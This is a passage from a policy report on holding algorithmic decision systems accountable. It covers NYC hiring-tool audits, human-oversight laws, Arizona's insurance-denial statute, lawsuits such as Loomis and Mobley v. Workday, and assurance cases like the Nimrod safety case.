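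Only nine (2.3%) of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and report that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The reports in the earlier study held about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. The two figures could therefore describe much the same products, although the first sounds more reassuring.

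Missing data make either figure uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues work out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x people's group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown people belong to this group and that the tool rejected every one of them. The city's worked example has 250 people of unknown sex or race. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84 to the white rate. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues concede that such an extreme case is unlikely. When they spread the unknown people across groups in proportion to the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8, compared with 70% under the extreme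 assumption.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rule allows test data when an employer has too few records, and about 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can show that the auditor's arithmetic works, but not how the tool treats anyone. Even real records may come mostly from other employers that use the same product with different cut-offs. These problems follow partly from the law's wording. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

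### Who checks the auditors

The city relied on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of that system, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants have no grounds for them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's reviewers checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody had yet ruled on these, but a gap that wide suggests that the first review was superficial. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

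The city has a similar difficulty with its own software. City & State (2026) reported in August that a state review had found the city was relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. Illinois has a stricter rule for employers. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), its law has since January 2026 required notice and prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, so an employer there cannot comply merely by publishing a bad result.

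Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. That is a serious failure by the standard this report applies to proofs. But the law lacked a threshold, a central list of tools and an active inspector, so this failure does not show that audits cannot work.

Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which researchers assigned auditors at random to randomly chosen factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported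 more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than unfair rejection, so the result may not carry over fully to hiring. But the experiment shows that researchers can test audit systems as rigorously as drugs, and that it matters a great deal who pays the auditor.

### Laws that require a human decision

Many governments let officials use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that take this approach, from statutes to risk score manuals. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

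A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid because even nominal human involvement can take a decision outside its scope. Most of the controversial systems in courts and child welfare already had a person making the final decision. Green objects to the other policies because people are bad at recognising which recommendations are wrong. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

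Green concluded in 2021 that the vast majority of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. That was a fair reading at the time, but later evidence is more mixed. The judge in Dane County did at least as well alone as the risk score would have, and better on some measures. Green also acknowledges an earlier exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened child-welfare calls overrode many of their algorithm's errors. People seem to do better when they have relevant information that the program lacks, such as what a caller said or what allegedly happened at an arrest.

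His second argument is that a useless human check can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This proposal also needs testing. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check even though its Participation Council asked the city to stop, so public review may change little without the power to refuse, which Green's proposal includes.

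*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online text) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand each system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of their own automation bias. For some facial recognition and other biometric systems, two competent people must separately confirm each identification, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

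An inspector can verify that a system has a stop button, but it is harder to check that the people overseeing the system notice its mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act concentrates on providers and so neglects causes of automation bias in the design and context of use. A warning in the manual will not help a caseworker who has too little time to review each file. The human oversight duty is also not yet in force, so there is no experience of how it works in practice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems for uses such as hiring, welfare and justice, and the later one to AI in regulated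 products such as medical devices.

An office could test its reviewers without waiting for the law. It could mix 50 recommendations it knows are wrong into their normal work, intercept the decisions before they affect anyone, and count how many of the 50 the reviewers reject. If they reject 15, they catch about 30% of such mistakes. The office can then try giving them more time or different information and measure again.

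### Two minutes for a denial

Health insurers in the United States use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and some states now regulate how insurers deny coverage. The first version of Arizona's bill, the House text of *House Bill 2175*, would have banned insurers from using artificial intelligence to deny a claim on grounds that involve medical judgment. The enacted text, Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), does not mention AI. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer rejects a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

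The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the law as prohibiting AI as the final decision-maker. The statute also covers a director who copies a nurse's recommendation or follows a paper checklist, but it sensibly still allows software to approve a treatment without waiting for a human. However, the word "solely" creates the weakness that Green found elsewhere, and the statute does not specify how long a review should take.

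If an insurer has 40,000 such denials a year and one medical director who works 1,800 hours, she has at most 2.7 minutes for each. Reviews could be perfunctory before AI too. Jude Odu, who once worked in a large insurer's appeals and denials department, recalls in WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* that nurses and a medical director would discuss a case for perhaps 30 seconds before the director said "Denied". This is one man's memory, but it is a reason to measure human review before making it the standard.

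A lawyers' note on Mondaq says that a reviewer needs the knowledge, authority and time to question an output. An insurer's doctor, for example, needs the patient's full record, the reason for the software's recommendation, and the authority to approve an expensive treatment without hurting her pay or career. Managers can undermine that authority by setting a target for how often reviewers agree with the software. Records help outsiders check the review. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that insurers must keep internal records of which medical director was responsible for denying advance approval, although the director no longer has to sign the denial letter.

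The Arizona law took effect after 30 June 2026, so it is too early to judge its results. A regulator could compare the change in denial rates after that date with the change in a similar state, and have independent doctors review a random sample of denials. The law will not have helped patients if the director signs the same denials as before but takes longer to do so.

### What appeals and lawsuits have established

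Unlike an audit report, a court can order an organisation to disclose documents, compensate people and change what it does. But lawsuits are slow, and a judge usually decides a legal question narrower than whether a system is safe.

*State v. Loomis* is the best-known case about a risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS score although the vendor kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed the use of such scores, provided that judges do not let them decide the sentence and that the reports carry written warnings about their limits. The court did not find that the score was accurate or fair. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. As Green notes, the Wisconsin court relied on judges to "exercise discretion" when they weigh a score. It treated that discretion as a safeguard without evidence that judges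 can tell when COMPAS is wrong.

New York's law puts duties on employers but not on the companies that supply their software, whose liability is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated. If vendors become liable, they will have a reason to fix a model that no single employer can inspect.

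nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. Families of patients sued in 2023, alleging that the insurer used it to cut off care too early. WLRN's interview with Odu repeats the lawsuit's allegation that nine in ten of the predictions that patients appeal are reversed. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

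Even if the nine-in-ten figure is correct, it covers only denials that patients appealed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals, 18 of them successful. The other 9,980 denials could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 90%. Some appeals may also succeed because the doctor sent a new document. To find the true rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of uncontested denials.

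The same example shows that appeals may do little to protect people. If a quarter of the 10,000 denials were wrong, appeals would have corrected 18 of the 2,500 errors. Green observes that a right to later human review puts the burden on people who may lack the means or knowledge to use it, and that they can be harmed before the review ends. For example, a patient who needs a nursing home this week cannot wait three months for a hearing.

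People also need reasons before they can object. American lenders that refuse credit must notify applicants and explain the refusal, whatever technology they used. New York City's hiring law gives job applicants less. Under the city's rule, employers don't have to provide another selection process, although DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" of the tool by requesting one.

### Medical software that skips approval

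The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before a medical device goes on sale. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to the note on Mondaq, the FDA's final January 2026 guidance concerns the line between such software and the devices the agency regulates.

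The exemption relies on a domain assumption that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so. The Kenyan clinicians described earlier often followed harmful advice, which casts doubt on this assumption. A regulator could ask for evidence of how clinicians use a tool, as well as evidence that it displays its reasoning.

Approval before sale also covers only the version that the regulator examined, and a supplier can change a language model after a hospital has bought it. In August 2026 the FDA opened a discussion on devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The discussion does not yet impose any duty, so it cannot count as a safeguard.

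### The case for not deploying

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make the most systematic case against deployment in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems, such as COMPAS, that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems and checked whether a set of objections applied to each.

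Most of the objections match problems described in earlier sections. A developer may predict something other than what matters, as with healthcare cost. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as seems to have happened with Wisconsin's dropout scores. The training data may describe other people, group differences may persist after technical repairs, and the person affected may have no way to contest the result. Many individual futures are also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that their objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them. They conclude that developers should have to prove that such a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove that it is.

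Defenders reply that without the software someone will still make the decision, and may make it worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), co-written by two of the researchers behind the theorem on risk scores, estimated that a program choosing whom to detain before trial in New York City could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. This is a serious argument for software, because every needless detention takes away somebody's freedom. But the figure comes from a simulation in which the program's ranking determines who is detained. When Dane County gave a judge risk scores to consider, crime and time in jail did not measurably change.

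Much depends on what replaces the system. In an invented example, a welfare office receives 1,000 claims, of which 200 contain an overpayment.

| Method | Investigations | Overpayments found | People investigated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Caseworkers choose | 350 | 150 | 200 |
| Random checks | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Banning the model would lead to 50 more needless investigations if caseworkers took over, and 70 fewer if the office switched to random checks, though the office would then miss many more overpayments. Someone who thinks a city has no right to judge people by statistical predictions can still support the ban, because that objection doesn't depend on the number of errors. To judge the ban, someone concerned about needless investigations would have to know what caseworkers do, which few offices measure.

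Weerts told Cursor that, in Amnesty International's view, the Dutch government has such a poor record with fraud detection systems that it should perhaps give them up. She partly agrees, but thinks a government could use them properly in some cases. She also points out that a well-run algorithm needs so many experts that it may be cheaper to prevent fraud in the first place.

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses outright, including predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime, so this ban also depends on how strictly people interpret "solely". Under the Act, the default is that most other systems are acceptable to build. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a toolkit whose first step is to justify using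 AI at all and compare it with alternatives. This step is sensible, and it is cheap if done before anyone has spent €500,000. However, the paper cites studies that found practitioners seldom use such toolkits, and a company that hopes to sell a product is unlikely to decide against building it.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in fields such as rail, defence and nuclear power often have to combine several kinds of evidence in one argument, called an assurance case or safety case. The argument starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. They break this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and explain why the smaller claims together justify the main one.

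For the benefits office that treats continued payment as its safe state, the main claim might be that it rarely stops a payment someone is entitled to. Part of the argument could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Software never stops a payment without a signature and a completed reply period | Formal proof | Another program can also stop payments |
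| Claimants receive the notice | Delivery records and calls to a random sample | Many letters come back |
| Caseworkers reject wrong recommendations | Results for planted errors | Caseloads double |
| Appeals restore payments quickly | Dates of appeals and repayments | Few people with valid cases appeal |

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the first row is the specification and most of the others are domain assumptions with evidence attached. The proof keeps its full value, but the table makes clear that it is only part of the argument. A claimants' group could challenge the weakest row without understanding formal logic, and managers can see from the last column when to reopen the case.

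Whether assurance cases prevent accidents is much less certain. In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson complained that most of the literature consists of opinions or instructions for writing safety cases, without data on whether they work. She also warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion.

The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although consultants and officials had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise. A competent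 safety case could have exposed the fault, so the disaster is evidence against that team's work more than against the method. But a benefits office should expect a similar failure if it writes its assurance case after signing the contract and pays the supplier to fill in the table.
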